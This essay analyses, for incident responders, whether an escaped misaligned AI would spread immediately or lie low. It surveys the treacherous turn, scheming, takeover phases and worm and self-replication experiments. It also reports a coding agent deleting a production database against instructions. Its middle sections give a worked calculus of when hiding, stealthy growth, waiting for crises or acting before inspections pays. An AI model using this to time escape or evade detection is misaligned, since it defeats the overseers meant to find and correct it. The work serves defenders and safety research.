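# Whether an escaped misaligned AI would spread at once or lie low, and what a quiet incident proves

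## What an escaped AI is and the two courses open to it

An AI system has escaped when it runs somewhere its developer can no longer reliably see it, correct it or shut it down. Suppose a company deletes all the escaped copies it knows about, and then nothing more happens for weeks. The company must eventually decide whether the incident is over, because its emergency team costs money and customers want the suspended services back. A few quiet weeks would be strong evidence that it is over if escaped AIs always spread as fast as they could, but much weaker evidence if the AI might have had a reason to stay small and wait.

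People now face versions of this decision. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, and the laboratories moved quickly to tighten security. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do, and that nobody can contain a system they cannot see.

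### Escape, misalignment and local incidents

Most writing on the subject uses the broader term "loss of control", but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found no common definition of it. They looked most closely at two definitions that large groups of experts had negotiated. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, control is lost when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, in its 2025 wording, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues discuss a real case in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under the Code but not under the Report, because getting the agent back under control was simple.

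The newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a slightly different test, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording and bases its scheme for responders on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The test is sensible for identifying catastrophes but awkward for the person in charge of an incident, who does not yet know how hard it will be to regain control and may believe that she already has. The definition of escape given at the start is closer to the Code's because it describes the present situation, which she can at least try to establish.

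It also leaves open how the AI got out. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, includes both theft of a model and escapes that the AI brings about itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that humans might release a highly autonomous system on purpose. The AI also doesn't have to leave the developer's own machines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment could run on those machines without the developer seeing it.

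A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model may never leave its developer's servers, and a stolen model may run elsewhere while doing exactly what its developers trained it to do. Having a goal does not require an inner life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines agency by behaviour alone. A system has agency if it keeps steering towards a particular outcome despite obstacles, as a chess program keeps steering towards checkmate. Calling an AI "patient" or saying that it "waits" is shorthand for this kind of behaviour.

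A local incident is a loss of control whose known effects reach no further than one firm, one sector or one country, though it may have wider effects that nobody has detected. Stix and colleagues sort incidents by severity, which is how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard the event is to stop. In their account, stopping it means both preventing the AI from doing anything further and interrupting the harmful process it has already started. A firm can usually observe whether the damage has stopped, but it has to infer whether the AI can still act.

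Stix and colleagues' scale for loss of control runs from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain and causes less than roughly $1.4 billion in damage, through "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" form that means something like human extinction. To graph their twelve concrete scenarios, they used a single estimate of economic cost for both severity and persistence. They think the two nearly match in those scenarios, which is plausible. But an AI that has done almost no harm and that nobody can find is very low in severity and possibly very high in persistence, and a single cost estimate would put it among the trivial cases.

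### Escaping, spreading and bidding for power

Discussions of runaway AI tend to conflate three events. Escaping means getting out of the developer's reach. Spreading means gaining copies, computing power or influence. An open bid for power means trying to win against people by acting in ways they will notice and resist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) moves directly from escape to an open bid for power, warning that once a single powerful system is loose, people may be unable to regain control. The main threat definition in *Signals in the Noise* describes an agent that does all three of the following: escapes, accumulates resources, and thereby causes significant harm. Combining these events is reasonable when planning against disasters, but a responder who used the definition as a checklist would not count a single silent copy on a forgotten machine.

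An escaped AI may well neither spread at once nor lie low. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour in training, Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out that a model which cares only about its reward on the current task might still try to escape, if escaping is a way to get the reward. Once it has the reward, or the task has ended, it may have no further reason to stay at large.

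The three also differ in difficulty. To spread without help, which Grey and Segerie call autonomous replication, a system has to cover its costs, obtain machines, keep its copies running and adapt when something blocks it. METR found a similar gap in difficulty in early 2026, when it assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents at those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but they could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to systems of late 2026. The distinction between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one still matters for any particular model.

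An AI may also gain influence long before it escapes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scenario for the United States government. The AI produces useful research, earns the trust of executives and persuades them to deploy it more widely and give it more computing power, all with permission. Its first step in the takeover itself is to set up a smaller system outside the company's supervision. It moves against humanity only once it has enough resources and influence to be confident of winning. An escape may therefore come rather late in the course of events, even if it looks like the start, and responders would want to know what the AI had acquired beforehand.

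### From immediate expansion to lying low

At one extreme, an escaped AI could expand at once, gaining copies, computing power or influence as fast as possible and accepting that it would be noticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* imagines an agent that someone has told to "survive and spread" and compares its likely behavior to that of a rogue state, which steals to finance larger projects. The nearest real example it gives is ChaosGPT, an agent that was told by its creator to cause harm but achieved nothing.

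At the other extreme, the AI lies low, staying small and inconspicuous so that it can act later from a stronger position. It might run one or a few copies and do very little with them.

An escaped AI could also take a course between these two extremes and spread slowly and inconspicuously. *Signals in the Noise* describes a scenario in which an AI inside a laboratory gathers resources and copies itself gradually over several weeks. By the time researchers notice that something is using more computing power than it should and try to isolate the system, several copies are already running elsewhere. The scenario is invented, so it is evidence only of what analysts worry about. In it, the AI's growth gives it away, but too late for the warning to be of much use. A responder who hears nothing for a month could be dealing with an AI that is doing nothing or one that is growing too slowly to be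 noticed. If it is growing, wrongly assuming that it is inactive does more harm each week.

The two courses are better understood as policies for a given moment than as types of AI, because an AI can move along the range between them. It might grow quickly for a day while nobody is watching and then go quiet, or sit still for months and then expand all at once.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the idea that a dangerous AI might bide its time comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A passage from it, republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes a scenario in which automated cars and military robots become safer over the years as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable AI in a closed environment, find that it behaves better with every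 increase in intelligence, and let it out. Bostrom calls what follows the treacherous turn: the AI cooperates while it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to reshape the world by its own criteria. Its good record was real, but an AI with bad goals would be expected to behave just as well while it was too weak to act on them.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, explains the same idea in terms of a capability threshold. An agent below the threshold does better by appearing friendly, since its operators could otherwise shut it down or change its goals. Once it is capable enough to resist them, it no longer gains anything by appearing friendly.

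Bostrom was writing about an AI that its makers are watching, and his argument changes somewhat for an escaped one. An AI in a laboratory gains its freedom by being seen to behave well, while an escaped AI keeps its freedom by staying unseen. This difference affects an objection that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made in 2016, that a system with limited resources would find actually learning human values much easier than learning to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes hard to maintain. The objection has some force against an AI that must keep up a performance every day for the people who built it. An escaped AI that talks to nobody has fewer lies to keep straight, but it has to worry about leaving traces, which is not obviously easier.

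Bostrom also divided a takeover into phases. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists four: researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself; the AI becomes the main force in its own improvement; it prepares covertly; and it carries out its plan in the open. Escape belongs to the covert phase, in which the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be nice and gets away from human control if it needs to. In Bostrom's sequence, the AI's intelligence has already grown explosively before it hides. An AI that escapes today may be much weaker. It would be hiding in the hope of becoming strong, and could easily fail to.

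Bostrom also suggests that an AI might let its developers terminate it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate the failure trust their next system more. This is speculative and would require a lot of foresight from the AI. If this happened, deleting every copy of the AI would not end the danger, because its developers could still build that successor.

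### What the question takes for granted

An escaped AI can choose between spreading and lying low only if it can follow a strategy. To do that, it must have goals that last beyond its current task and be able to plan ahead. It must also know that it is an AI, that people may be looking for it, and what they would do if they found it.

Carlsmith sets out similar requirements for what he calls scheming, which is performing well in training in order to gain power later. The model needs situational awareness and goals that reach beyond the "episode", the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Whether scheming serves those goals depends, among other things, on whether they extend far enough into the future to cover an escape or a takeover, and whether the attempt is likely enough to succeed. Carlsmith roughly estimated a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed, situationally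 aware model of somewhat better than human ability, trained by the standard methods of 2023. This is a personal judgement about models in training, so it cannot serve as the chance that a particular escaped AI is lying low. Still, Carlsmith took scheming seriously enough to write a long report on it and thought it less likely than not.

There is some experimental evidence that an AI can know its own position. Grey and Segerie break situational awareness into knowing what one is, recognising the circumstances and acting on both, and they describe experiments in which the model Claude 3 Opus behaved differently when it believed that monitoring was lighter. It is harder to establish that an AI has lasting goals. Wasil and colleagues' scenarios assume, among other things, that AI agents are goal-directed and that developers cannot control those agents' goals. They accept that some of the threats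 would be considerably less likely if all their assumptions were false. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a severe loss of control requires three conditions: the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it, and a setting that gives the opportunity. It adds that experts disagree about how likely such an outcome is.

A system that lacks these traits does not choose between spreading and lying low. An agent that copies itself because of an error in its instructions will spread until something stops it, like a computer worm. An agent that broke out to finish a task will stop when it has finished. With systems like these, silence probably does mean that the activity has stopped, so the responder first needs to find out which kind of system escaped. The AI's records from before the escape may help if they show plans that go beyond the task.

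### Three explanations of a quiet incident

Suppose that the responder cannot rule out a system capable of strategy. A local incident has gone quiet, and there are three explanations.

The AI may be gone, either because the staff found every copy or because the last copy stopped when its machine shut down for an unrelated reason.

An escaped AI may survive but be unable to grow. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that gaining capability can take computing power, data, and trial and error limited by how fast the real world gives feedback. An escaped copy mostly lacks these, which a developer has in quantity. If building the model took enormous resources, improving it could take even more. METR's agents of early 2026, which could start something small but not sustain it against determined opposition, would probably have ended up in this group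 or the first. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes METR's judgement that they could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company. That judgement does not rule out a small deployment, or one at a company that was not investigating. A stranded AI does little harm, but cheaper computing power or a careless person could let it grow.

The escaped AI may instead be waiting, either inactive or growing too slowly for anyone to notice. In that case, it could expand now but doesn't, because it expects a later attempt to go better.

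All three possibilities would leave the same empty log. How likely each one is depends on the kind of AI and on how well anyone was looking, and each calls for different work. If the AI is gone, the company can repair its systems and move on. If a copy is stranded, investigators need to find it before its circumstances improve. If a copy is waiting, they also need to find it, while bearing in mind that the search may change what it does.

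## A model of when waiting pays

An escaped AI that delays its bid for power may grow stronger, but it may also lose its chance because someone finds it, a rival system overtakes it or its own goals change. A one-line formula captures most of this trade-off and shows which facts about an incident would matter. Nobody has measured the formula's quantities for a real system, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

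### The rule for waiting

Let the success probability P(T) be the probability that an open bid for power would succeed if the AI made it T months after escaping. Let the loss rate L be the rate at which a waiting AI loses the opportunity to make that bid. If L is constant, the probability that the AI still has the opportunity after T months is e^(−LT). At L = 0.1 a month, that is about 90% after one month and 30% after a year.

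To succeed, the AI has to last until T and then win, so its overall chance is

V(T) = P(T) × e^(−LT)

Suppose that P is 0.20 today and will be 0.23 in a month. Waiting improves the AI's prospects by 15% and, at L = 0.1, costs it a little under 10%, so it should wait. If P is 0.60 and will also rise by three points, the improvement is only 5%, and it should act. In general, waiting pays as long as

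P′ / P > L

where P′ is the speed at which P is rising. What counts is proportional growth, so a weak AI has more reason to wait than a strong one that is gaining the same number of points a month.

The formula assumes that the AI gets one attempt, that failure finishes it, and that it cares only about winning. Under these assumptions, an AI whose chance of success has levelled off at 1% should make its attempt immediately, because a 1% chance is better than none. Few people would expect a sensible agent to do that, and this odd result disappears once the AI also values staying free.

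### An S-shaped chance of success

P cannot grow by the same proportion forever, because it cannot exceed 1. A simple way to build in the limit is to let P follow an S-curve:

P′ = kP(1 − P)

Here k is the growth rate. While P is small it grows by a fraction of nearly k each month, and it slows down as it approaches 1. This would suit an AI whose early gains make later gains easier, until there is little left to gain. Dividing both sides by P turns the waiting rule into k(1 − P) > L. The AI therefore waits until P reaches

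1 − L/k

and then acts. If P is already above that level when it escapes, it acts at once.

An AI that starts with P = 0.05, with k = 0.5 a month and L = 0.1, waits until P reaches 0.8. On an S-curve, the odds of success, P/(1 − P), grow by the same factor every month, in this case about 1.65. The odds therefore take about 8.7 months to rise 76-fold, from 1 to 19 to 4 to 1. The AI's overall chance of success is 0.34, nearly seven times its chance if it acted on the first day.

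With L = 0.45, the AI waits only about 1.5 months, until P reaches 0.1, and then acts. Its overall chance is 0.051, compared with 0.050 if it had acted at once. Above L = 0.475, it doesn't wait at all.

| Loss rate L (per month) | P when the AI acts | Months of waiting | Chance of lasting that long | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 10.3 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 8.7 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
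| 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.9 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.23 | 0.069 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.051 |
| 0.475 or more | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |

At L = 0.1 the AI has only a 42% chance of lasting the 8.7 months. So lying low can be the best plan even though most AIs in that position would never make their attempt. A responder who saw many such incidents end without an attempt could easily conclude, wrongly, that none of the AIs had been waiting to make one.

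The AI also loses little by acting somewhat before or after the best date. With L = 0.1, its overall chance of success would be 0.28 if it acted after six months and 0.29 after twelve, compared with 0.34 at the best date. Even a responder who knew P, k and L exactly would therefore struggle to predict the month of an attempt.

The S-curve itself matters little. If P rose by a steady two percentage points a month instead, the AI would act under the same rule at P = 0.02/L, which is 0.2 when L is 0.1. It matters more that P's proportional growth eventually slows, because the AI would keep waiting for as long as that growth stayed above L.

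### When staying free has a value of its own

Many goals don't require winning. An AI that wants to run some computation, or to collect some kind of reward, may be able to do a little of it every month while nobody is looking. Let b be the value of one month spent free, as a fraction of the value of winning. If b is 0.05, twenty months in hiding are worth as much to the AI as a successful takeover. Waiting now pays as long as

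b + P′ > L × P

On the left is what a little more waiting brings, and on the right is what the AI risks losing by it.

Even a small b can lengthen the wait a good deal. With b = 0.05, the AI facing L = 0.1 acts at P = 0.91 after 10.5 months, instead of at 0.8 after 8.7. The change is much larger for the AI facing L = 0.45, which now acts at P = 0.37 and waits 4.8 months instead of 1.5. It would act at once only if L exceeded 1.475, which would leave it less than a one in four chance of lasting a month. The threshold is this high because an immediate bid has a 5% chance of success, so the AI would lose its freedom 95% of the time.

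If b is greater than L, the AI never acts, because the total it can expect from hiding, b/L, is then worth more than certain victory. The AI has to value hiding quite highly for this to hold, but less so if its prospects are poor. For example, if P levels off at 0.3 because the AI is stuck on weak hardware, then at L = 0.1 a value of 0.03 a month is enough to keep it in hiding permanently.

In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one commenter suggests that an AI might weigh the expected costs and benefits of a violent or unlawful takeover and decide against it. Someone replies that the post's argument already allows for this, since it supposes an AI that could take over very easily and with a very high chance of success. I think the arithmetic supports both views, because an AI with P near 1 and a small b bids for power, while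 one with a low ceiling on P and a moderate b doesn't. An AI that never bids for power is still at large, though, and it would reconsider if its circumstances changed.

### Now or never

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the same choice and reaches a starker answer. It models when a self-interested AI would seize control from the people who can switch it off. The AI earns one unit of reward for each time step in which it is running. It discounts future rewards, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the next step is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. While the AI is under human control, there is a fixed chance at each step, 1% in the main example, that people shut it down permanently.

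If this AI stays put forever, each step counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 as much as the step before, once for the discount and once for the risk of shutdown. The steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25 units. If it confronts its overseers instead, it loses C units once, gains nothing in that step, and then runs undisturbed forever, which is worth 99 − C in total. So it confronts them if C is below 48.75, roughly half of the most it could gain.

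The result depends heavily on how patient the AI is. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown per step, the AI fights only if the penalty for fighting is below about 3.74. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, it would not fight even at a penalty of zero, because it would lose a step's reward now to protect a future it hardly values. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI without strong alignment or outside controls will end up in confrontation by default. He also gives a separate result about people striking first.

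In this model, the AI fights immediately or not at all. Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds and that its cost and the risk of shutdown stay constant, so the AI faces the same choice at every step. If fighting is worthwhile at step 100, it was already worthwhile at step 1, and waiting only added needless risk. The waiting rule above gives the same result under the same assumptions. With P fixed at 1, P′ is zero and the rule reduces to b > L, which is either always true or always false.

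The analysis therefore excludes lying low from the start. Saklakov concedes in a footnote that matters would be more complicated if waiting could raise the chance of success or lower the cost. For an escaped AI of modest ability, the choice between acting at once and lying low depends on whether waiting would do either.

Confrontation looked urgent because the AI was assumed to gain nothing from delay, and a small change to that assumption can make waiting better. Suppose the only downside of confrontation is that it can fail, and that failure means shutdown. In the main example, fighting now beats staying put forever only if the chance of success is above 51%. An AI with a 5% chance would be giving up 50 units for an expected value of about 5. Now suppose the chance is 60%, so that fighting beats never fighting, but will rise to 60.2% at the next step. That increase is enough to make waiting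 one more step worthwhile.

Saklakov's discount factor does carry over to the escaped AI. Discounting the future by 1% a step affects the decision as much as an extra 1% risk of shutdown at each step. An impatient AI will therefore behave as though L were higher than it is, and may act early even when nobody is close to finding it.

### Waiting for the right occasion

An AI might also wait for an outside event, such as a war or a disaster that would keep people busy, even if its own strength isn't growing. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out the logic of this kind of waiting for a government that holds a double agent, a cracked code or a secret weapon. Using the resource risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event.

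In Axelrod's model, the stakes vary from event to event, and the government has no influence over them. The best policy is to set a threshold, let every event with lower stakes pass, and use the resource at the first event that reaches it. Axelrod illustrates this with a dice game in which waiting for a better roll costs money. The averages he gives fit a price of $3.50 a roll and a prize of $3 for each point on the die at which the player stops. Stopping at the first roll, whatever it shows, earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, which is the best result. Holding out for a six loses $3, so setting the threshold too high can be worse than having none.

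Axelrod also notes that it matters whether the risk to the resource builds up per event or per year. If it builds up per year, a government has reason to use its resource on something smaller during a long peace, when important events are rare. An escaped AI is in much the same position because L also builds up per year, so it should settle for a lesser opportunity in quiet times than in a year full of crises.

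Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to governments that know of a secret weakness in a rival's computers. They describe the resource by two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth is the chance that it will still work if the owner uses it. Let R stand for Persistence, S for Stealth, w for the discount factor, q for the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and G for the average gain when they do. The value of the resource is then

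V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wRV

The first part covers periods in which the owner uses the resource, takes the gain and may still have the resource afterwards. The second covers periods in which the owner holds back. Solving for V gives qG / [1 − wR + qw(R − S)], and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev worked through an example in which the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount factor is 0.9 and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes. At 0.8 the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3, and at 1.0 for at least 4. Higher Stealth favors using the resource sooner. With Persistence held at 0.8, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3 if Stealth is 0.1, but should use the resource all the time if Stealth is 0.8, because using it then makes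 it no less likely to remain usable. Rare but very large stakes favor waiting. If the six payoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of a fully persistent resource should wait for the fifth level instead of the fourth.

Persistence is closely related to the loss rate. At L = 0.1 a month, an AI's Persistence is about 0.90 over a month and 0.30 over a year. Stealth has no counterpart in V(T), because an open bid for power uses up everything the AI has. But Stealth applies to smaller steps, such as acquiring a bit more computing power. If the AI can take those steps without drawing attention, it should take them early and often and delay only the conspicuous move. This would look like slow, inconspicuous growth, between immediate expansion and lying low.

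The two models also differ in what ends the wait. In V(T), the AI acts when it has become strong enough. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the resource never improves, and its owner acts because the world has changed. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be saving its best resources. A responder would make the same mistake by treating an AI's inactivity in ordinary months as a guide to what it would do in a national emergency.

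Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four real cases, including the following three. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably had low Persistence because it depended on four separate undiscovered weaknesses, but it had good Stealth and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high, so the model favors early use, which is apparently what happened. Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco had little Stealth, and the company had it cleaned up within days, but Iran presumably felt it had to respond quickly. China carried out industrial espionage in ordinary times, perhaps because it expected its methods to go out of date soon or many targets not to notice.

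The fourth case goes against the model. In 2010, during a dispute over a detained fishing captain, China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals, of which it controlled 97%. The threat could have lasted for years if China had kept it in reserve, and using it prompted other countries to develop their own supplies. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute.

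This is fairly weak support. In the first three cases they infer the stakes or the expected Persistence partly from the fact that the attack took place, which leaves enough freedom to make most decisions look rational. The rare-earth case may be more informative for anyone worried about an escaped AI, because it suggests that a capable actor can give up a lasting advantage for the sake of a minor dispute.

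In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin similarly argue that the stakes are too poorly defined to be useful, and that the model shouldn't draw them afresh each period because tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. They also want it to include the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned of the alleged tapping of Angela Merkel's phone. In their own model, if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the weapon should be used at once or never, which is also Saklakov's result.

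The best moment to act falls between the first and last dates only when the gains can change over time. Paulson and Griffin simulated gains that rise or fall at random, with 10,000 runs of ten steps each. When the gains moved in small steps, the best moment was usually the last one, and when they moved in large steps, it usually came near the start. But with their figures for Stuxnet, immediate use was always best when the steps were small and best only about 35% of the time when they were larger. They also picked the best moment for each run after seeing the whole run, which a real attacker cannot do. The simulations are better evidence that changing conditions make the best moment more variable than that they make it earlier or later.

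A later model covers an actor that can take many small gains, each of which makes its opponent a little more suspicious. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) describes a player who secretly knows what his opponent will do and can either exploit this or guess wrong on purpose. The opponent estimates how often the player guesses right, and ends the game for good once that estimate passes a limit. An impatient player takes everything he can until she ends the game, while a patient one fails often enough that she never does. A player of intermediate patience fails a few times to get some extra successes, then lets the game end.

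Wang's formula shows how patient the player must be to keep the game going forever. If the opponent breaks off when her estimate passes one half, he must value the next round at about 62% or more of the present one. If she breaks off at one tenth, he needs about 93%. A more suspicious opponent makes restraint less rewarding, so the player grabs sooner. But Wang's opponent follows a mechanical rule and never notices the strange pattern of failures, which a competent investigator might. Wang suggests adding a constant chance that the game ends for unrelated reasons, like the routine password changes that shut out a lurking hacker. This chance would be the equivalent of L.

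### Errors, unknowns and sudden changes

All of these models describe an actor that knows its own situation. An escaped AI has to estimate P and L, and it may be badly wrong. Suppose the true L is 0.1 but the AI estimates it at 0.45. It acts after 1.5 months, and its overall chance is about 0.09 instead of 0.34. If the true L is 0.45 but the AI estimates it at 0.1, it waits 8.7 months, with a 2% chance of lasting that long, and its overall chance falls from 0.051 to under 0.02. Either mistake is better for people on average, though the first leads to an open attack that a better-informed AI would have delayed.

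Experience may not correct such errors. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyzes an agent that chooses between honesty and deception according to its beliefs about the risk of getting caught. If successful deception is worth 10 to the agent, honesty 6 and failed deception 0, deception is the better choice only when the risk is below 40%. Suppose the true risk is 60%, but the agent considers only risks between 10% and 30%. It will keep choosing deception even after being caught, because it cannot conclude that the risk is higher than 30%. An escaped AI with the same defect could make a bid that was never in its interest. The argument that a rational AI would wait therefore depends on the AI having good judgment, which a system just capable enough to escape may lack.

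Not knowing how hard people are looking can, by contrast, make an AI more patient. Imagine an AI that thinks L is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If it knew L was the average, 0.5, it should act at once, for a 0.05 chance of success. But given its uncertainty, waiting 8.7 months gives it an overall chance of about 0.17. Waiting almost certainly ruins its chance if L is 0.9, but that chance was small to begin with, and waiting improves its chance a great deal if L is 0.1. Each month it survives also makes the lower figure more likely, so an AI that has already been quiet for months has some reason to stay quiet.

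The formula also treats L as constant and P as smooth, but in practice either could jump. Take the AI with L = 0.1 again, four months after its escape, when P has reached 0.28. If L suddenly rises above 0.36, perhaps because investigators have started on the right set of machines, the AI does best to act immediately. Suppose instead that the AI knows an inspection at the four-month mark will end its chance with some known probability. It does better to act just before the inspection if that probability is above about 44%, and to keep waiting if it is lower.

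Jumps in P can justify very long waits. Under the basic rule, an AI whose P is stuck at 0.05 should act now. But suppose there is a small chance each month of an event that would raise P to 0.8, such as a crisis or a careless person giving the AI a large amount of computing power. At L = 0.1, waiting is better if such an event happens more often than about once every twelve and a half years, even though the AI would probably lose its chance long before that much time had passed.

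## The case for spreading at once

Organized opposition to an escaped AI is weakest on its first day. Its developer may not know it has gone, and nobody has traced its route, canceled the passwords it uses or warned other companies. Investigators will do these things over the following days. Each step takes away some of the AI's access and raises the loss rate L, so an AI that means to expand would seem to do best by starting before the investigators do.

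### Computer worms and the head start

The best measurements of how much a head start helps come from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next. Slammer, which began spreading on January 25, 2003, was the fastest worm up to that time. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calculates its speed using data from networks that record incoming traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

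Network operators could easily recognize Slammer and block it without disturbing other traffic, and many sites were doing so within an hour. This eased the congestion but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, concluded that the worm had spread too fast for any human response. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

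An AI that could grow like this would have little reason to hide first, since it would finish growing before L could matter. But having many copies would not necessarily give it a high success probability P. Slammer infected 75,000 machines but could only use them to send more copies of itself.

The outbreak also shows how long a weakness can stay open when nobody exploits it. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier, and all those machines still lacked it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that WannaCry and NotPetya also exploited a weakness in 2017 for which a fix had been available for months. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. Defenders tend to hurry only once they know about a threat, and rapid spread is likely to alert them. So the head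 start is a strong reason to spread at once if someone has already raised the alarm or is about to, but a fairly weak one if the escape has gone unnoticed.

A program can also spread fast and then lie low. Moore and colleagues noted that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped spreading once it had infected everything it could, and then stayed dormant on 75,000 machines. They thought that if the spread had lasted only ten minutes, investigators would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and could never have identified many of the infected machines. Responders should therefore not be reassured when odd activity stops after a few minutes.

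### Why a large model spreads more slowly

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long. In May 2026 the safety group Palisade Research reported that AI models could break into deliberately weakened computers and launch working copies of a model on them. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* put the file that had to be transferred at about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of Slammer. A 100-megabit connection could in principle send Slammer to 30,000 addresses a second, but it would need more than two and a half hours to send the model file once.

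The receiving machine must also be able to run the model. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes a run in which a fairly small model, which needs one high-end graphics processor, spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one instruction and stopped it after three steps. Each step took a little under an hour on average, but every target machine had a planted flaw, so this rate is closer to a maximum than to a forecast.

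Guan and colleagues' experiment gives a better idea of how fast an AI can spread when it has to work out how for itself. They built an AI-driven worm without any features to help it hide, and released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. In seven days it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines (62%), doubling roughly every day and a half.

Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about sixteen doublings. That would take a little over two minutes at Slammer's initial speed, ten hours at the speed of Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled every 37 minutes, and nearly four weeks at the AI worm's average speed. The last figure is rough and probably too long, because a worm on a small network soon runs out of targets, which lowers its average speed. Still, a company that takes a day to respond would have been far too late for Slammer but would be reasonably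 on time for the AI worm.

Some infected machines lacked a suitable graphics processor and had to send their queries to others that could run the model, so there were fewer independent copies than infections.

The strongest models face tighter limits on copying themselves. In its tests, Palisade asked the GPT and Claude models to install Qwen, an open model made by Alibaba, instead of copies of themselves, because their own files are not public. Jeff Watkins, an AI executive at a consultancy, told Live Science that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because of the resources it would need. A frontier AI that spread by installing a smaller model would gain helpers that were weaker than it and might not share its goals.

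A model's size also makes its spread easier to notice. In *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Landymore quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new machine would be far too conspicuous for a skilled attacker. O'Reilly also considers Palisade's test machines much easier to attack than a real company with even moderate monitoring.

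Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. The success rate of Anthropic's models in Palisade's tests rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and the models of late 2026 are stronger still. Hardware is likely to remain an obstacle for longer, although Guan and colleagues' worm used a model that fits on one processor. The speed of past worms is thus a better guide to how fast a small, efficient model might spread than to how fast an escaped frontier model might, since few machines can run a frontier model.

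### When copies protect and when they expose

If an escaped AI is on only one machine, someone could find it and shut it down, or a technician could wipe the machine for some other reason. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, fears a case where an AI has copied itself to thousands of computers and nobody can shut it down.

Suppose investigators have a 5% chance of finding any given copy of the AI in a certain period. With one copy, the AI has a 5% chance of being eliminated. With ten copies, if investigators find or miss each one independently, they have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding all ten (0.05^10), but about a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^10). If finding one leads them to all the rest, making ten copies has raised the AI's risk of elimination from 5% to about 40%.

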